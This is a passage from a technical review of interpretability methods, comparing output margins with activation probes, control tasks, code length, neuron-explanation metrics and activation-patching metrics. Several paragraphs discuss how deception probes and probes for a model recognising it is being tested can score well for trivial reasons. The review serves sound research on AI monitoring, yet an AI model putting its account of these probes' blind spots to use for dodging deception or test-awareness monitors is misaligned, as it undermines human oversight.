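Comparing the model's 50% with the probe's 0.964 in this table changes both the metric, from accuracy to AUROC, and the access, from output to activations. The difference between the two scores therefore can't be attributed to either change alone.

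AUROC can measure all the steps, because the AUROC of yes-or-no answers equals their balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 here. Replacing the answers with the margin raises AUROC to 0.887, and replacing the margin with the probe raises it to 0.964. About five sixths of the total rise therefore comes from using the margin instead of the answers, which requires only access to the output probabilities. The fitted threshold accounts for 31 of the 39.8 points of accuracy between the model and the probe, or 78%.

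Comparing the margin's AUROC with the probe's is the fair test of what internal access adds. Even this comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the probe learned from 1,160 labelled trials in each round and the margin needed none. A classifier trained on the same labels using only the output probabilities would be a stricter baseline.

A bias towards one answer can also affect a comparison between two accuracies. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a linear classifier on the activations ranked pairs of numbers with over 90% accuracy, while the models' answers were right only 50 to 70% of the time. Training fits the classifier's threshold to labelled data, but the models' answers get no such adjustment. Such a bias could therefore explain some of the gap, and the AUROC of the models' margins between the two answers would show how much.

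Probes can also have bad thresholds, as in the lie-detection contest. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), the best threshold for judging medical statements ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 for one language model, depending on the writing style.

### Larger models

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, free-form reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
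| Accuracy, forced choice of YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin (95% interval) | 0.057 to 0.096 | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.000 to 0.019 |

The 4B model's margins were already nearly centred on zero, so a fitted threshold had almost nothing to correct. The 8B model's threshold was also fine, but its free-form accuracy was 8.4 points lower than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and the researchers counted these as errors. Among the other 1,087 replies, its accuracy was 93.7%, slightly above the 4B model's.

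Larger models can also lean strongly towards one answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found extreme biases in current instruction-tuned and reasoning models, some towards yes and others towards no. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "No" on yes/no questions, with larger and instruction-tuned versions usually less biased. An evaluator who sees only balanced accuracy would mistake such a bias for a lack of knowledge.

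### Three diagnoses and an inverted ranking

When a model's answers are at chance, Villuri and colleagues use two further measurements to distinguish three explanations. All values in this table are AUROCs.

| Diagnosis | Answers | Margin | Probe | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misplaced threshold | about 0.5 | high | high | One fitted number or worked examples |
| Verdict inside the model but missing from the output | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | high | Access to activations |
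| No verdict found | about 0.5 | low | about as low | None |

Qwen3-0.6B's problem on the logic task is mainly a misplaced threshold. To test the other diagnoses, the researchers built a maze task in which an ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, and the candidate states where it ends up. Each false candidate is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the candidate alone does not reveal whether it is true. A probe given only the candidate had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. The model again answered YES to everything.

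On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, which Villuri and colleagues classify as no verdict. With 1,600 trials, a useless probe would usually score within 0.03 of 0.5, so the activations probably contained some trace of the answer, but too little to be useful. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. More than half of the probe's rise above chance was therefore absent from the margin. This is closer than any result on the logic task to a verdict that is present in the activations but missing from the output.

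The table omits the case where the margin ranks answers backwards. Villuri and colleagues found this case when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03. Reversing the answers would fix this, but moving the threshold wouldn't.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, objects to the threshold explanation mainly because some models tend to rank false statements above true ones. One test uses negated statements, such as that the city of Bokaro is not in China. Before instruction tuning, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B almost always answered "False". Judging by those answers alone, a misplaced threshold could have been the only problem with either model. Laubrock's sensitivity figures for their margins correspond to AUROCs of about 0.71 for OLMo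 and 0.27 for Apertus, while probes reached 1.0 on both. A new threshold would help OLMo a little and Apertus not at all. After fine-tuning on example conversations, both models ranked nearly all the statements correctly.

The objection is sound, but it is less clear whether these models internally represented whether the negated statements were true. Every statement in the set is negated, so a probe trained on it could reach 1.0 by detecting whether the city and country match and reversing the result, even if the model had not processed the word "not". Laubrock's other results fit this reading. A probe trained on plain statements ranked the negated ones backwards in both models before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards.

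Laubrock also asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and the margins often ranked the texts backwards. With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, the ranking improved in 8 of 11 tests on short chat messages. So labelled examples can do more than shift a threshold, at least where a model otherwise relies on the wrong cues.

### What a correctness probe may be reading

A probe might detect an altered conclusion because the sentence sounds odd, without using the premises. Villuri and colleagues checked this by removing the premises from the model's input. The AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of the signal was in the candidate conclusion. With the candidate alone, the AUROC was 0.933 on negations but only 0.592 on role swaps, which exchange who does what to whom while keeping the same words. With the premises included, the AUROC on role swaps was 0.915.

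The probe's AUROC was 0.968 across all the alterations, including those made by fixed rules. Negations and similar flips raise this figure because they make up most of the altered conclusions. The average is 0.900 when each type of alteration counts equally. For a claim about logical reasoning, the role swaps are better evidence than either figure.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes a way to put such figures on one scale. It expresses the probe's score as a share of the distance between a floor, the score that simple inputs can already reach, and a ceiling, the highest score the full input allows. With the candidate-only probe as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, the full probe covers 79% of the distance both overall and on role swaps, although the raw AUROC gains are 0.145 and 0.323, respectively.

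Controls matter even more when a model writes its own answer, as in most studies of hidden knowledge. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions and trained probes to predict which were correct. They compared the probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete. When they graded the conclusions by matching keywords, which also distorts tests of hallucination detectors, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. With labels from two stronger language models, the classifier reached 0.947 on the 4B model's conclusions and the probe only 0.818. These models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so their errors were easy to spot.

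The keyword labels also created false signal because they depended partly on the form of the answer. Anything that tracked that form could predict the labels, on new structures as well as old ones. Switching to the judges' labels cut the share of answers counted as fully correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. Villuri and colleagues conclude only that this kind of experiment can't show whether the activations contain anything more.

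Other studies give mixed results:

- *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) ran a similar control on 7,227 trivia answers, with word statistics and text lengths, and found that these could not account for its probes' results.
- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of correctness by about 3 points or less over features of the prompt. They added 7.4 points when the task was to predict whether a model would refuse or make something up. Refusing is a decision the model makes, so its activations must contain it, whereas correctness also depends on the facts.

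A probe can also detect question difficulty. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether that answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. On a second set of questions, adding activations to a baseline that included information about each question's difficulty raised the AUROC by 0.053, with an interval that includes zero.

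The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of answers to the same question, so question difficulty can't fully explain its performance. But a classifier that only counted words in the same 48 tokens did so in 75% of the pairs, which means the signal could be read from the text without the probe.

### Is the remaining gap hidden knowledge?

One could reply to Villuri and colleagues that a probe advantage of 0.008 to 0.076 is still hidden knowledge. They accept this, describing the remainder as "real but thin". By the formal definition, even a thin advantage counts if chance can't explain it. The gap on the easy mazes was 0.118, which suggests that the advantage isn't always so thin.

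An AUROC gap of 0.010 can also matter more than it appears to. If the scores for valid and altered conclusions followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepted 1% of altered conclusions would accept about 71% of valid ones using the 4B model's margin and about 82% using the probe. At a balanced threshold the benefit is smaller, a net gain of 22 trials out of 1,200, because the probe corrected 52 of the 4B model's 82 errors but made about 30 new ones.

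"Hidden" may be too strong a word for some of these results. Reasoning raised the 0.6B model's accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%, so a user without access to the activations could get equally good verdicts by letting the model reason. The word is also misleading if it suggests that the model deliberately withholds information, because these experiments give no evidence of a motive.

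The claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the output goes further than the evidence. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, the problems were synthetic and in English, and the researchers did not intervene on the activations to test what causes the offset. A misplaced threshold also can't explain the 40% gap in factual knowledge, because that figure comes from comparing rankings, and the baselines already included P(True), which ranks answers the same way a logit margin does.

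*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test with multiple-choice questions. It used 50 labelled questions to find a direction in the activations that separates correct from incorrect answers. Across 12 models and three knowledge benchmarks, this direction was less accurate than the best way of reading the models' choice of answer letter in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26 points. But it beat cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer texts, in 34 of the 36. A researcher who used only cloze scoring as the baseline would have found hidden knowledge in almost every comparison. A strong baseline doesn't always remove the direction's advantage, though. On a fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the direction beat the output for 11 of the 12 models, by as much as 41.3 points.

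The baseline also has to measure the same thing as the probe. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into chains of arithmetic. Probes detected the corrupted chains with AUROCs above 0.98, while measures of the model's uncertainty about its next words reached at most 0.70. But a model can predict its next words with high confidence after a wrong number and still identify the number as wrong when asked. Asking the models whether an earlier step contained a mistake, and computing the AUROC of their YES–NO margins, would show how much of the gap in AUROC depends on access to the activations.

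## Probes and neuron explanations that score well for trivial reasons

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may show how much the probe can memorise rather than what the model represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a small neural network as a probe, and it identified the part of speech of 97.3% of words from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. When they replaced the real labels with random ones, the same kind of probe still got 92.8% right.

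### Random labels as a control

To make the random labels, Hewitt and Liang picked a part of speech at random for each word and used it everywhere that word appeared. If they picked "noun" for "love", it counted as a noun even in "they love it". They call this a control task. A probe can do well on it only by memorising each word's label, which helps on new text because most of its words also appear in the training text. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

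| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real labels, but the largest is far better at memorising, so its accuracy is the weakest evidence about ELMo. The ranking of ELMo's layers also depends on the metric. With a linear probe, the first layer gives higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because it makes individual words easier to identify.

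That suggestion also points to a weakness of control tasks. A random label depends only on the word, and the activations encode the word, so the score on random labels reflects the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe got 74.5% of random labels right, about 20 points below its result on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike any real language task, because the best strategy is to memorise the labels of known words and guess the most common label for unknown ones.

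Selectivity can be negative. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) probed two small language models at many points in training for grammatical properties that depend on the rest of the sentence, such as the distance between linked words. The probes predicted random labels more accurately than real ones at every point. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so a negative value doesn't show that the information is absent.

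### Code length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how hard it is to learn the labels instead of how many the finished probe gets right. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations x₁ to xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁ to yₙ and wants to send them to Bob. If they share a probe that gives label y the probability p(y | x), Alice can send label yⱼ in about −log₂ p(yⱼ | xⱼ) bits, by a standard result in information theory. A label therefore takes fewer bits when the probe gives it a higher probability. The total for all the labels is the probe's log loss in base 2, summed instead of averaged.

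Bob doesn't have a trained probe, however, and Alice would have to pay to send him one. The online code avoids this by having both of them train the same probe as the labels arrive:

1. They agree on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seed.
2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels.
3. Both train a probe on those t₁ labels, so they end up with identical copies.
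4. Alice uses this probe to send the next block, up to label t₂. Both then retrain on all t₂ labels, and so on until the last label.

If ℓᵢ is the average log loss, in bits, that the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels has on the next block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K + Σ (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) ℓᵢ

The code length is the probe's total log loss as its training set grows, with each label scored before the probe trains on it. A probe that predicts well after training on few examples gets a short code.

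Two hypothetical probes are trained on 800 replies, half of them deceptive. After training on all 800, both are 95% accurate on new replies. At each stage of training, the probability a probe assigns to its predicted label equals its accuracy. Encoding a label with a probe of accuracy a then takes an average of −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits.

| Labels trained on | Labels sent next | Fast learner: accuracy | Fast learner: bits | Slow learner: accuracy | Slow learner: bits |
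| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 100.0 | 50% | 100.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 95% | 28.6 | 50% | 100.0 |
| 200 | 200 | 95% | 57.3 | 60% | 194.2 |
| 400 | 400 | 95% | 114.6 | 80% | 288.8 |
| Total | 800 | | 300.5 | | 683.0 |

Sending the labels without any probe would take 800 bits. The fast learner saves well over half of that and the slow learner saves about 15%, even though their final accuracies are the same.

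Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Encoding the roughly 950,000 labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels | Code, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (before any context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
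| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

At layer 1, accuracy differs by less than 6 points between real and random labels, while the code for the random labels is more than five times as long. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels, but their code is still much longer. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0. Eight were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten produced a shorter code for the real labels.

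They describe accuracy as wrong in those eight cases, which seems a little harsh. Layer 0 represents a word the same way in every sentence. That is enough to determine the word's random label but not whether "love" is a noun or a verb, so the layer does contain more of what the probe needs for the random labels. Code length also reflects how hard the labels are to learn. The real labels follow patterns that many words share, whereas the probe has to learn the random ones word by word. A second version of the code includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and prunes units the probe doesn't need. At layer 0, it left 33 and 49 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real labels, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

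Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Layer 1 had the higher accuracy on the real labels with one random seed and layer 2 did with another, but layer 1 always had the shorter code.

Because code length is computed from log loss, it also penalises overconfidence. If the fast learner stated 99.99% each time and was still right 95% of the time, each error would add 13.3 bits and its total would rise from about 300 to 565 bits. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that the labels were hard to learn.

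A short code also doesn't show that the probe learned the intended concept, since a shortcut may be easiest to learn. In Jayabahu's game about a secret bit, for example, the code length on conversations with allies could not show whether a probe tracked the true bit or the required answer.

### Information that a limited observer can use

An intercepted message in code may contain an enemy's whole plan and still be useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that depends on the observer. Let V be the set of predictors the observer is able to use, for example all linear probes. The usable information that X carries about Y is

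I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For a reader who can't break the cipher, the usable information in the encrypted message is close to zero.

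Processing can never increase Shannon information, but it can increase usable information, as decryption does. A model computes its activations from the text, so by Shannon's measure a layer can't contain more information than the text does about whether a statement is true. The layer can, however, put that information into a form that a simple probe can use, which matters for what it means to say that the layer "encodes" the statement's truth. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a layer may also contain a lot of information about a label but little that a linear predictor can use.

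In the example with 800 replies, both finished probes lower the log loss from 1 bit per label to 0.29, so both show at least 0.71 bits of usable information per label. Their code lengths differ because code length also reflects how hard the predictor is to find, which usable information leaves out.

Log loss can also make a probe that found real information look as if it found none. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) used a linear probe on a model that reads images to predict which of four answer letters was correct. For one version of the model, the probe was right 66% of the time, against 25% by chance, and its selectivity was above 25 points. But its log loss was 1.307 (with natural logarithms), slightly worse than the 1.267 from always predicting the letters' overall frequencies.

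The problem is probably that the probe is badly calibrated. A rule that gave 66% probability to the probe's preferred letter and split the rest evenly among the other three would have a log loss of about 1.01. So an observer who can recalibrate the probe in this way gets at least 0.25 units of usable information. The definition of usable information uses the best predictor in V, and a badly calibrated probe can be far from the best.

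### What recent truth and deception probes report

Few studies of truthfulness and deception seem to report code length. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) is fairly typical. It reports AUROC (0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes), the area under the precision-recall curve, accuracy and a score that combines precision and recall. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adds calibration error and the Brier score. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* cites Hewitt and Liang's warning about probe accuracy but relies on AUROC for its results.

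Related work still uses the older methods. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses code length to test explanations that highlight parts of a text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) calculates selectivity with AUROC instead of accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the way to tell whether a probe's accuracy is meaningful.

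Leaving out control tasks matters less for truth probes than one might expect. Control tasks detect memorisation that carries over to the test data because the same words occur in the training and test data. Aiersilan trained each probe on about 280 answers, with thousands of activation values per answer. A linear probe can fit almost any labels on so few examples, but fitting random labels wouldn't help it on new answers, so a high AUROC on new answers already rules out simple memorisation. A shortcut that works in both the training and test data is the bigger danger. Aiersilan's answers came from the benchmarks rather than the models under study, a practice that *PARALLAX* (2026) found can inflate AUROC by up to 0.43.

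Memorisation is a serious concern when the same items recur across training and test data. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked two models for the catalogue numbers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, then tried to detect made-up numbers. The same numbers could appear in both sets. For Qwen2.5-7B, a detector given only the model's number reached an AUROC of 0.983, much as the word alone is enough to predict Hewitt and Liang's random labels. Adding activations to a baseline of output-side information raised AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B. On multiple-choice questions the gains were 0.029 and 0.060, and the gain for Llama fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of the response.

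Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use a control better suited to truth probes. They wrote statements about invented things, such as that the city of Staakess is located in Marbate. A model can't have learned whether such a statement is true, so a probe that measures the model's knowledge should not confidently label it true or false. Common probes often did. No metric can reveal this problem on a test set that contains only true and false statements.

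The same doubts apply to probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, writes that the standard set by control tasks "has not reached" this area. The usual score is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers, which gives full credit for a backwards ranking and picks the best of 24 to 36 attempts. In the usual test set, the "testing" examples are artificial multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so a probe can largely separate them by form alone. Noël found that a direction in the activations with no information about testing reproduced a substantial part of each published score.

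### Scoring an explanation of a neuron

Interpretability researchers also try to explain single neurons with descriptions such as "fires on legal text". To score an explanation, they run many passages through the model, record how strongly the neuron responds to each, and have people or another model label the passages that fit the description. They then measure how well the labels match the responses.

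A common shortcut is to show people only the passages that activate the neuron most and ask whether the explanation fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall, the share of activating passages that fit the explanation. It does not measure precision, the share of passages fitting the explanation that activate the neuron. The explanation "contains words" would have perfect recall for every neuron in a language model.

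F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of passages that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 100,000 passages, and those 100 are the only contract clauses in the data. Four explanations of this neuron score as follows.

| Metric | "Contract clauses" (100, correct) | "Liability clauses" (50, too narrow) | "Legal text" (1,000, too broad) | "Formal writing" (10,000, far too broad) |
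| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.991 | 0.901 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 | 0.950 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The explanation "formal writing" gets perfect recall, although the neuron is inactive on 99% of formal writing. Its balanced accuracy is 0.950 because the 9,900 formal passages that don't activate the neuron are only a tenth of all the passages that don't activate it. F1, IoU and correlation all give the explanation low scores.

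### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests for metrics. Both start from a neuron and the concept that describes it best. The missing-labels test randomly removes about half of the concept's positive labels, as if the explanation were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, as if the explanation were too broad. A useful metric should give a lower score in both tests. A metric passes a test if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. They apply this rule both to real vision and language models and to simulations of perfect neurons.

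Five of the 18 metrics clearly passed. The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score fell.

| Metric | Labels removed | Labels added | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
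| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
| AUROC, explanation predicts activation | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| AUROC, activation predicts explanation | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

Most failures come from rare concepts. If a perfectly explained neuron fires on a share π of inputs, doubling the number of inputs labeled positive lowers balanced accuracy by π / [2(1 − π)]. The drop is 0.056 when π is 10%, but only 0.0005 when π is 0.1%. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 in both cases. In the simulations, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels test for concepts that appear in more than 10% of inputs.

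The 0.001 cut-off is a matter of choice, but Oikarinen and colleagues report that their findings don't depend much on the exact settings. With perfect labels, balanced accuracy would rank the correct explanation first by only 0.0005. In practice, a few labelling errors would outweigh a difference that small.

Balanced accuracy penalizes overly broad explanations of rare concepts too little because it does not depend on the base rate. This property was an advantage when comparing lie detectors on data with different shares of lies.

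Studies of deception probes report the AUROC in which activations predict the label, which has the opposite bias. If researchers describe the contract neuron as "liability clauses", the 50 other contract clauses count as false alarms, but the AUROC is still 0.99975 because they are among 99,950 passages that aren't liability clauses. A probe that responds equally to all suspicious text could similarly have an AUROC of 0.995 for deception if suspicious but honest text made up 1% of the honest examples. Researchers need a test set with plenty of suspicious but honest text to find out that the probe detects more than deception.

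A metric that otherwise passes can fail because of how the passages are sampled. Earlier work often scored explanations on passages of which half activated the neuron strongly and half were random. With 25 of each, there is about an 80% chance that the random half contains no legal text that leaves the contract neuron inactive. In that case, "legal text" would get the same score as the correct explanation. Under this sampling, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60.3% of neurons, down from 99.9%.

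Passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good metric. Oikarinen and colleagues also took neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and checked whether each metric scored the correct explanations above the incorrect ones. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best with 0.88, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87, though cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. F1 and IoU scored 0.81, barely ahead of balanced accuracy with 0.80, so failing the extra-labels test doesn't always make a metric much worse at picking the right explanation from a list. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation under the mixed sampling scored 0.66.

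## Tracing a model's computation with logits or probabilities

An explanation can match a neuron's activity perfectly even if the neuron has no influence on the model's answers. To find out which parts of a model do affect an answer, researchers change activations and watch the output. The standard technique, activation patching, needs two similar prompts with different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and three runs of the model:

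1. Run the first prompt (the clean one) and save the activations.
2. Run the second prompt (the corrupted one) and record the output, which should favour "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace one activation with the one saved from the clean run.

If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information about the landmark. Researchers repeat the third step for each component, such as an attention head (which moves information between positions in the text) or an MLP layer (which processes each position separately). Components with large effects are candidates for the circuit, the set of parts that together produce the behaviour. Researchers can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, which tests whether an activation is necessary for the answer "Paris" rather than sufficient to restore it.

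### Measuring how far the answer moved

There are five common metrics:

- the logit difference, which is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" (the same quantity as the YES–NO margin, used here to measure a component's effect)
- the probability of "Paris"
- the log probability of "Paris"
- the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens are from those in the clean run
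- accuracy or rank, meaning whether "Paris" is the top answer or where it comes in the list

The table shows a patch that lowers the logit difference by 2 from each of three starting values. The probabilities come from the same formula as for YES and NO, with "Paris" and "Rome" as the only candidates.

| Logit difference | Probability | Log probability | Top answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 → 2 | 0.98 → 0.88 | −0.02 → −0.13 | Paris → Paris |
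| 0 → −2 | 0.50 → 0.12 | −0.69 → −2.13 | tie → Rome |
| −4 → −6 | 0.018 → 0.002 | −4.02 → −6.00 | Rome → Rome |

The same change in logits lowers the probability by 10 percentage points in the first row, 38 in the second and less than 2 in the third.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that logits are a more natural unit than probabilities. A transformer adds each component's output to a running total, the residual stream, and the logits are a linear function of that total apart from a rescaling step. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but not to the probability.

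Using probability also makes a component's measured effect depend on which other components are active. Suppose two components each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at 0. Restoring either one alone raises the probability by 38 percentage points, restoring both raises it by 48, and then removing either one lowers it by 10. Measured by logit difference, each component's effect is 2 whether it is restored alone or removed from the pair, as long as neither component affects the other.

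### Components that work against the right answer

The correct continuation of "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified the attention heads that handle such sentences in GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model. Three "name movers" promote "Mary", and two "negative name movers" suppress it. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the first systematic comparison of patching metrics, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested which heads each metric would detect. They corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

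In the corrupted runs, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03. A negative head, which works against "Mary", could therefore lower that probability by at most 0.03, and it had to lower it by 0.027 to be detected. One negative head lowered it by 0.022, so the probability metric missed it, while the logit difference and KL divergence both detected it. When the researchers replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005. The probability metric then missed both negative heads, but the logit difference still detected them.

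This floor is a problem only when the patched run starts with a low probability. On clean prompts, "Mary" had a probability of about 0.48, so removing a negative head there could have raised it substantially. Zhang and Nanda did not test this case.

In the first test, all three metrics detected the same six other heads and missed two of the three name movers. When the first "John" and the first "Mary" were changed to random names instead, logit difference found all three name movers and both negative heads. KL divergence found all three name movers but neither negative head, and probability found only one name mover. So which words are corrupted can matter as much as which metric is used.

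### Where a model recalls a fact

Kevin Meng and colleagues argued that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, recalls facts in its middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda revisited this with 145 pairs of prompts, patching five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at every token position. For each metric, they summed the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided the result by the same sum for the subject's middle tokens.

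| Corruption method | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Add random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the researchers replace the subject, the last token appears far more important than the middle tokens if they measure probability, but only slightly more important if they measure logit difference. When they use random noise instead, the last token appears less important than the middle ones by logit difference.

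The curve that turns logits into probabilities probably explains much of this. The logit difference averaged 6.85 on clean prompts. Each prompt in a pair also served as the other's corrupted version, so runs with a replaced subject started at about −6.85. With only two candidate answers, a patch that adds 6 to this difference raises the probability of the correct answer by 30 points, while a patch that adds 2 raises it by 0.7. A threefold difference in logits becomes a more than fortyfold difference in probability. We can't tell from these ratios which metric is right, because nobody knows independently where GPT-2 XL recalls these facts.

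Dividing by the starting probability can exaggerate a peak even more. An earlier study of arithmetic in GPT-J found a very sharp peak at certain layers using a metric based on relative changes in probability. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the peak and traced it to the tiny starting probabilities in the denominator.

### Partial effects and changed answers

A patch can shift the logits a lot without changing the answer. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) patched single directions within GPT-2 small's activations, trying to make the model name John instead of Mary. Their graded metric is the share of the logit difference between the two names that the patch removes, so at 100% the model on average prefers neither name. Their all-or-nothing metric is the share of patches after which the model answers "John".

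| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A direction in an MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Before patching, the odds are typically 33 to 1 in favour of "Mary". Removing 46.7% of the logit difference reduces them to about 6.5 to 1, so the model still answers "Mary" nearly every time. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded metric because several components usually contribute to the answer, and three with this much effect would together change it.

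They then show that the MLP direction is an illusion. It combines an inert part, which differs between the two prompts but can't affect the output, with a part that can affect the output but normally hardly varies. Patching along this direction uses the difference in the inert part to activate the other part, which doesn't happen on ordinary text. Most of the effect disappears without the inert part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the preference for "Mary". The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all its effect without the part that the name movers don't read.

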